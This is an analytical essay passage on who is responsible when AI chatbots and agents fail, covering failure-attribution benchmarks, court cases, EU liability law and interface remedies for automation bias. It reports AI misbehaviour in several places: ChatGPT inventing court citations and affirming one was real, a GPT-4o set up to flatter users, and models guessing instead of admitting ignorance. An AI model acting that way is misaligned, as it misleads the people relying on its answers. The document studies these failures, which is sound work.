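A convincing diagnosis of a failure can still be wrong, and a developer who acts on it could easily fix the wrong thing. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failed runs by agents that operate computer screens or act in simulated physical environments. The best system at diagnosing them, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record, scored 45.5 out of 100 overall. It scored 75.7 for backing its diagnosis with evidence, but only 39.3 for locating the original error and 35.6 for identifying its type.

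### Do failures have one right cause?

Low scores like these are based on the assumption that the experts' answer is the only correct one. Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption. Three experienced AI engineers independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, only two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent.

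Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. One engineer may count it as an error when agents start by writing code instead of searching the web, while another thinks either approach is fine. In's team argues that models seem bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When the team ran each model several times and compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking, all the models did much better than chance.

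Experts can defend different answers, so a model's answer that differs from a single label isn't necessarily wrong. But nobody reran the failed tasks with the marked steps corrected, so some of the steps that only one engineer marked may have been marked by mistake. Experts can also agree on the facts but disagree about what the agents should have done, and rerunning the tasks wouldn't settle that.

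### Rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened during the run. They want researchers to restore the run to just before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the agent continue.

*DoVer* (2025) edits an agent's plan or message partway through a failed run and restarts the run from there. In one set of tests, 18 to 28 percent of the failed runs then succeeded, and in another, on maths problems, 49 percent did. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that an LLM attributes failures better when it has the full record, and better still when it can also replay the run.

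When editing one step rescues a failed task, that step may not have been the only one at fault. The edit was enough to fix the outcome, but a good enough later instruction can make up for an earlier mistake.

Replay also has to reproduce the original situation, which is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from an agent test in which tools failed at random, then restored each moment and continued with a fixed script. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the original, and at 20 percent, 20 did. The saved copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tools failed after the restart. When the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

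Five copies restored from the same moment always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The test involved no LLM, and none of the departures changed its final score. But a researcher who changed a prompt and then saw a different outcome could have mistaken an effect of the random numbers for an effect of the prompt. Exact replay may be impossible for commercial models that run on a provider's servers, so researchers may have to compare many runs with and without the change.

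A company can replay a failed conversation to look for its cause without assuming there is only one. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery business. After a reviewer confirms that a conversation went wrong, the system reruns it where possible, separately varying the model, the company's written instructions and the software tools. If the system can't isolate the cause, it records "multi-cause" or "unknown". Only failures traced to the model become training data, because otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool.

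Those labels don't provide percentages, as the Shapley value would. A company deciding what to repair is probably better off with the labels, since a false 65–35 split could send engineers to the wrong component.

### The missing user

Jiang and colleagues' list of causes covers the model, the instructions, the tools, the reviewing process and the infrastructure, but not the customer. If a customer leaves out the order number, the list has no category for that omission, although the model may be at fault for not asking. Most other tools have the same gap. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets an LLM name several responsible agents or none, but only from a list of the agents in the system. If the person who set the task left out a necessary fact, the failure will most likely be attributed to an agent or to nobody.

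This makes sense for developers, who can fix an agent but can't change how customers behave. It also makes a high score on these benchmarks weak evidence that a tool could divide a failure between a user and a model.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) is an exception on the theoretical side. It considers an AI that suggests treatments for an intensive care patient and a clinician who can overrule it. The AI's choice at one point affects the patient directly and also affects what the clinician does next. The paper proposes a way to measure how much of the effect on the patient passes through the clinician, which requires estimating how the clinician would have responded to a treatment the AI never chose.

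That estimate is the hard part when one of the parties is a person. A researcher can run Marta's chatbot a hundred times with a fuller prompt, but can't test whether a clearer question would have made Marta look at her leg, because she has since learned about blood clots. Other people could take her place, as in the Oxford trial, but their answers would again give only an average.

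## Who is held responsible when both contributed?

Researchers can stop at recording that a failure had several causes, but a court hearing Marta's case would have to decide who pays for the harm done by the three-day delay. A Florida pastor filed a similar case against OpenAI in California in July 2026, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, and that he put off seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

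Judges can decide who is responsible without knowing exactly how much each party contributed to the failure, but they need a view of what each party owed the others. Users, providers and deployers can each make a good case that another party owed more.

### What each party owes

The first reason to hold users responsible is that they make the decision. Only Marta can feel her calf or compare it with the other leg, and no model can detect whether she has described everything. Some users also have clear evidence that the machine is wrong, as Skitka's students did from their gauges.

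The argument is stronger when the user is a professional. Doctors and lawyers have the training to question an answer, and their patients and clients pay them to do so. The patients and clients usually don't see what the chatbot wrote, so they can't protect themselves from it. If a lawyer could blame a software company for an unchecked answer, the client would be paying for judgement that nobody had exercised.

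Providers control whether a model asks questions, how confident it sounds and what it does when facts are missing. They can also foresee over-reliance, because psychologists have documented it since the 1990s. Unlike Marta, who sees one conversation, a provider can study millions and fix a problem for everyone. It can also spread the cost of rare injuries across all its customers through its prices.

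The legal scholar Guido Calabresi generalized this reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that a loss should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In the sore calves case, that is probably the provider, which could train the model to ask about swelling. Under the same principle, users can also be responsible. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, which is far less work than building a model that never invents one.

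Deployers choose the setting, the workload and the training. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. The department's guideline tells her to use an AI system, and she believes it diagnoses better than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76 percent chance of a condition that fits the symptoms, so she starts treating it. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is very risky.

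The doctor made the decision, and a court might find her negligent if a specialist would have got it right. But the hospital gave her too little time and told her to trust the system. Holm and colleagues compare overruling the system to overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They accept that a doctor who follows obviously flawed advice can be negligent, but argue that in many settings even a conscientious doctor will predictably follow some bad advice.

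The main disagreement is over how far people are excused for a mistake because it was predictable. Drivers who speed are responsible even though car makers can foresee that some will, but those drivers know they are choosing to speed. Marta didn't know that the swelling mattered, and the junior doctor had good reason to think the system was more likely to be right than she was. Predictability is a better excuse when the person had no practical way to act differently.

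### When blame falls on the nearest person

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system at that person's expense. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, notes that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

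Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* gives the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one example. In the 1979 accident, a control-room light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the light to mean it was shut.

Naughton's column also mentions the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive as they got used to the automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

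The Uber case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the driver's job was to watch the road and she could have done it. The term applies when blame is out of proportion to a person's control, so anyone who uses it has to show how much control the person had. For a chatbot user, that means finding out what information the model gave them and whether they could have checked it.

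Rules meant to keep people in control can also create crumple zones. Many governments let officials use algorithms for important decisions as long as a person reviews the result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't make the corrections the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore reduce scrutiny of algorithms without reliably reducing the harm, and that an agency can adopt a flawed system and avoid accountability for the results.

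Green's argument depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. The experiments on automation bias support it, but people do sometimes catch errors. Green's proposed remedy allows for this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than rely on a reviewer's signature.

### Would people still check?

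A common reply to both arguments is that people check less when they aren't held responsible for mistakes. The earlier test for whether a check is worthwhile shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic tool is wrong one time in fifty, that a doctor's check would catch four in five of its mistakes, and that each missed mistake costs the patient £100,000. A check is then worth £1,600 on average (0.02 × 0.8 × £100,000). If it takes £20 of the doctor's time, it is always worth doing. But if the tool's provider pays for every mistake, a doctor who thinks only of money saves £20 by skipping the check and loses nothing.

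This reply is strongest for professionals, whose mistakes mainly hurt other people. It is weaker for Marta. She could die of an untreated clot, so she has every reason to avoid one whether or not anyone would compensate her family, but she doesn't know what to check.

A user's duty to check helps only if it changes what people do. In the experiments on automation bias, telling people they were responsible had little effect. But those experiments were short and had little at stake, so they don't show that the threat of a lawsuit has no effect. The law can hold both the user and the provider responsible, so keeping the user's duty doesn't require releasing the provider from its own.

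### How observers divide the blame

Moral crumple zones would matter less if juries and the public judged these cases evenly. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether people do in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). They asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

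When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may therefore react too weakly to faulty automation, and say regulators shouldn't leave safety standards for these cars to juries. It is uncertain whether people judge chatbots the same way, since a driver who fails to step in is physically present and the danger is visible.

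Two experiments on medicine are closer to an information task. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI and whose patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, people judged doctors more favourably for following it than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one got no similar benefit.

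Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked people to imagine that they were jurors in a malpractice case. In both versions of the case, a radiologist had missed the same bleed in the brain. Of the participants, 50 percent sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73 percent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

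A radiologist who learned of these results would have a reason to defer to the AI. Overruling correct advice makes a lawsuit harder to defend, while missing something that the AI also missed carries no extra penalty. A legal duty intended to make professionals think for themselves could therefore make them follow the AI more often. Real juries, however, hear from experts and discuss the case, so their verdicts may differ from these individual answers.

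### Lawyers, an airline and OpenAI

American judges have had little sympathy for lawyers who file material that a chatbot made up. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The fine was also for standing by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

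In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions were false. But it refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the false quotations either. The court treated checking as a job for both sides, although it fined only the lawyer who filed the brief.

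An ordinary customer did much better in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow that. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, and the chatbot's reply had included a link to it. The airline also suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

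The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of an airline's website was accurate and another wasn't, and it ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held responsible for its chatbot.

Moffatt and the New York lawyers both trusted a chatbot without checking its answer. The lawyers had a professional duty to the court, and anyone could have looked up the cases they cited. Moffatt was asking a company about its own policy through a tool the company provided for that purpose. No one in either case had to work out how much of the error was the chatbot's.

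Unlike those two cases, *Raine v. OpenAI* involves a claim against the company that built the model. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The case is relevant here because OpenAI has argued that a user's misuse caused or contributed to the harm. It isn't about an information task in the usual sense, although Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and similar tasks, according to Fortune (2025).

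TechSpot quotes OpenAI's response, which attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company points out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide or self-harm and relying on the output as a "sole source of truth or factual information". Because of the second rule, a person who trusts the chatbot too much, which is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, also misuses it in the provider's sense by breaking its terms.

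The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reports. Fortune reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, which would make it harder to call the use unforeseeable. OpenAI counters that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats.

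Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can still reduce the compensation by the user's share of the fault. If the jury put Marta's losses at $100,000 and her share of the fault at 30 percent, she would receive $70,000. Jurors set these percentages by judgement, without any formal measure of blame.

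These rules apply only if ChatGPT is a product. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raine family argues that it is a defective one because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, the families will probably have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI was careless. A federal judge in Florida took a middle position in a 2025 case against another chatbot company, Character.AI. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas or expressions in its output.

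That distinction could be awkward for someone like Marta. A chatbot's failure to ask about swelling looks like a design problem, but a wrong statement about strained muscles looks more like content.

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, order of 3 February 2026), a judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused them all until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported the coordination and Adam's father opposed it. The lawyers who requested it argued that designing a chatbot to seem human was "deceptive and foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users".

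By July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

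### What EU law requires

The European Union has answered some of these questions in legislation. Its AI Act sets safety requirements for AI systems, and a new Product Liability Directive sets out when injured people can claim compensation from manufacturers.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to triage emergency patients. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

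These rules partly answer Green's criticism because they put duties on the organisations as well as on the reviewer. But awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, and Article 14 doesn't require a trial showing that a particular reviewer catches a particular system's errors. A general-purpose chatbot like Marta's also usually falls outside the high-risk category.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

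The new Product Liability Directive comes sooner, applying to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new one expressly treats software as a product, which removes much of the argument that is delaying the California cases. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that seems likely.

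A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. A provider therefore couldn't escape a valid claim merely by citing a warning in its terms against relying on the answers.

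If a doctor carelessly follows a defective diagnostic tool, the tool's provider still owes the patient full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of it from the doctor or hospital. But if the injured person was at fault, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. Marta's silence about the swelling could affect her compensation only if a national court found her at fault for it, which seems unlikely for someone with no medical training.

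A bigger obstacle for Marta is that the directive's preamble excludes information from its definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like that column or like a malfunction in the software that produced it.

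The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It applies mainly to manufacturers and sellers, so a claim against a clinic for overworking its nurses would still depend on national negligence law. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been delayed, claimants can't use them to trigger this presumption until they apply.

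### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose that patients should not have to prove who was at fault. The usual approach treats AI as advice and holds the clinician responsible. They argue that as AI improves, following it becomes sensible, so patients will find it harder to show that a doctor who did so was negligent. Fewer patients should be harmed, but those who are will be less likely to get compensation.

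Suing the provider has its own difficulties. Two systems that each identify 97 percent of patients with a certain cancer will probably miss different patients, so a case that one caught and the other missed doesn't show that either is defective. A patient would also struggle to prove that a provider should have foreseen an error that nobody can explain.

Under a no-fault scheme, the patient would have to show only that the outcome of treatment was unexpected and harmful. New Zealand has had such a scheme for personal injuries since 1974. People it covers can't sue for damages, but they don't have to prove negligence. From 1992 to 2005, patients did have to show a medical error. The reforms that removed this requirement gave more people access to compensation, and the cost rose.

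Cost is the objection that most often stops countries from adopting a no-fault scheme. Another objection is that a scheme that blames nobody may do less to deter carelessness, including careless checking. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could pay the patient first and then try to recover the money from AI developers whose design or manufacturing had caused the harm. The patient might still sue for negligence if a clinician had clearly breached their duty. These changes would bring back much of the argument over fault, but in most cases the fund would have to handle it, after the patient had been paid.

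Holm and colleagues limit their proposal to AI that advises professionals. A scheme for chatbots that people consult at home would be harder to run. Marta had a clot before she typed anything, so the fund would have to estimate how long she would have waited without the chatbot's advice and how much harm the extra delay did. It would also have to decide whether a wrong answer from a chatbot counts as unexpected when the provider's terms warn that it can happen.

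## Should effort go into the model, the interface or the user?

A compensation fund would pay Marta only after the harm. Preventing it means changing what she knows about chatbots, what she has to do in the interface or how the model behaves. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, but the results are hard to compare because some trials count the wrong answers people accept, while others collect ratings of how much people trust a chatbot or how useful they find it. A remedy can change those ratings without preventing errors.

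Counting accepted wrong answers isn't enough either, because a person who rejects everything accepts none. An experiment has to include right answers too.

### Training and general warnings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as one possible remedy for automation bias. Training, the obvious way to do this, has had modest results. After learning about automation bias, Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed no fewer unannounced events. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, planted errors still misled doctors who had 20 hours of training. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

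A warning label takes almost no effort by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues tested three of them on 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to take the user's side. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

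The plain label had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to make amends. The experiment was large enough to rule out more than a small effect on either outcome.

People may find it easier to discount a doubtful fact than a flattering opinion of themselves, so labels might work better in information tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues leave that question open. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt it. People stop noticing a message that appears under every answer, and they may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest.

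### A warning about one answer

A label that is the same on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation they could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors.

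Some of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw a nudge, a design feature that steers people without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

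For comparison, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points in the first trial, although the model and the doctors were different. The doctors who got the nudge saw both parts of it, so the result doesn't show which part helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because the other part, ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, was the same for every case.

The study may overstate how well the traffic light works, though, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the three checking models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other models may make the same one, and the doctor would then see a reassuring colour next to a wrong answer. The nudge also needs three extra models for every recommendation. If those models can spot a bad recommendation, a provider could instead use them to correct the model's output before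 any doctor sees it.

### Making people think first

Interface designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple ways of explaining the AI's answer, in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, and it most helped people who enjoy mental effort.

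But people also followed the AI less when it was right. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the two effects left them not significantly better off than people without an AI. They seem to have relied on the AI less without getting much better at choosing when to rely on it.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

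Which question users are asked can matter more than whether they are asked one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before judging the result, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

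People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest bad plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance, so neither design was clearly better than no forcing. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two designs by asking its users would have picked the one that led people to accept more bad plans.

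### Two opinions and a synthesis

Goh and colleagues' trial, in which doctors with GPT-4 did hardly better than doctors without it, prompted an attempt to improve the interface. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions that made GPT-4 act as a diagnostic partner, and tested it with 70 American doctors on the same written cases. In one version, the doctor answered first and then pasted the case and the answer into the system. In the other, the doctor saw the AI's analysis of the case before answering. The system could then list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

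| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual reference sources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with either version than with their usual resources, but neither version differed significantly from the AI alone, so the result was augmentation rather than synergy. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors using ordinary GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent. The AI alone did about equally well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the design with the improvement over that score.

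They may be right, but no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot. Their doctors also had more experience with AI (only 8 percent had never used a generative model, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial) and had watched a demonstration of how to paste in the whole case. Siden and colleagues found that input style made no clear difference in the earlier trial, which is some evidence against pasting as the explanation. The 75 percent baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who went on to consult the AI, so their gain of 7 points includes any benefit from looking at the case twice.

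Answering first, which many forcing designs require, brought no advantage in this trial. Doctors who did so scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. The doctor's answer may have influenced the AI. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, and 3 percent of the time otherwise. The AI sometimes relied on the doctor's answer even when instructed not to. An obvious fix, which the trial didn't test, is to let the doctor answer first but keep that answer from the model until it has produced its own.

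The workflow has drawbacks. A case took about 11 minutes. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, cases took roughly a minute and a half longer when the doctor answered first. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's view raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. In 10 percent of these cases, the system failed to show the synthesis at all. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence on whether a synthesis helps doctors catch a bad recommendation.

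### Making answers easier to check

A tool that makes checking easier should lead people to check more, and some evidence fits this. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem.

Liao and Sundar built a way to check answers into a chatbot. McVerry (2026) describes their experiment for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each of 477 people asked a health chatbot one question and got a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Each person saw either a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer, an optional button for checking it, or nothing.

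The icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but people who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button's effect is hard to judge. A larger problem is that every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell true answers from false ones or made them doubt the chatbot in general.

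*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a new format for reasoning traces, the written records of a model's intermediate steps. These traces usually come as continuous text. Schröppel had a model write each step with its goal, its assumptions and links to the earlier steps it used, so that a reader could check each step separately. He gave 80 people four maths problems with the model's solutions, two right and two wrong. Some participants saw the new format and others saw ordinary traces.

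People rated the new format as easier to use and more useful, but they correctly judged only 62 percent of the solutions, compared with 68 percent for people with ordinary traces. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the new format helped. The new traces were about three times as long, so making each step easier to check may not have made the whole solution quicker to check.

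### Models that ask for missing facts

The most direct remedy for Marta's problem is a model that asks about swelling and recent travel. Models often fail to identify what to ask, and *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) proposes an easy way to help. The method adds to the model's instructions a list of information it may lack about the user, such as their health, deadlines, dependants, past attempts and feelings. Anything the user hasn't mentioned is labelled "unknown".

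They tested five models on 30 requests for advice from each of ten invented people. With the list, the models pointed out about twice as many relevant gaps. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 2.6 per reply to 5.8. Harmful advice also became rarer, falling from 19 to 3.7 percent of replies with Llama 3.3 but only from 14.3 to 10.3 percent with Qwen3. Usefulness ratings fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 5 for two models because they asked questions before giving advice.

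When the models were given stored facts about the person, as chatbots with a memory are, every model pointed out fewer gaps in the information than it did without them. The models also made up details in 4 to 12 percent of replies, compared with 1 percent or less without the stored facts. A chatbot that remembers Marta's running habit could more confidently tell her that she has strained a muscle. However, an LLM judged all the replies, and the models' questions weren't tested on real people.

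*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how answering questions affects people. In the study, 180 adults made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by including a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen, so anyone could have caught the mistakes by checking the recommendations against them.

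| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check. They accepted 60 percent of wrong recommendations when the mistake was about something the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it was about something else. Being asked seems to have made them treat that part of the decision as settled. Their recommendations were also tailored to their preferences, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the better fit.

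This doesn't make questions a bad remedy, because the researchers fixed the number of mistakes in advance. In real use, good questions should make mistakes rarer. The share of all answers that are wrong and slip through is

e × a

where e is the share of answers that are wrong and a is the share of those that people accept. In this experiment, questions raised a from 0.39 to 0.52. They would still reduce the number of mistakes that slip through if they cut e by more than a quarter. Breda and colleagues' study of Fitbit users suggests that interviewing can do this. Their figures imply that wrong lists of diagnoses fell from roughly 41 percent to 25 percent when the AI interviewed people, a cut of about two-fifths. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but on these numbers the questions are worth asking.

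### Models that admit ignorance

When the missing fact is one the model doesn't know, rather than one the user left out of the prompt, the useful reply is "I don't know". Models vary widely in how often they give that reply. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly, and reported the results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

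| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how many questions the model can answer, as well as on these percentages. In an invented example, one model can answer 80 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, so it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines 8 questions. Another can answer only 50 and guesses on 4 percent of the rest, so it gives 2 wrong answers and declines 48. The first model is more useful to someone who will check its answers, but the second is safer for someone who won't.

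The range matters for attribution because these are all recent models, so a provider whose model usually guesses can hardly argue that guessing is unavoidable. The benefit to users of a more candid model is less certain. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, many people copied an AI's wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have skipped. An AI that declined to answer would have given them nothing to copy, but the researchers didn't test one.

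### Confidence that tracks accuracy

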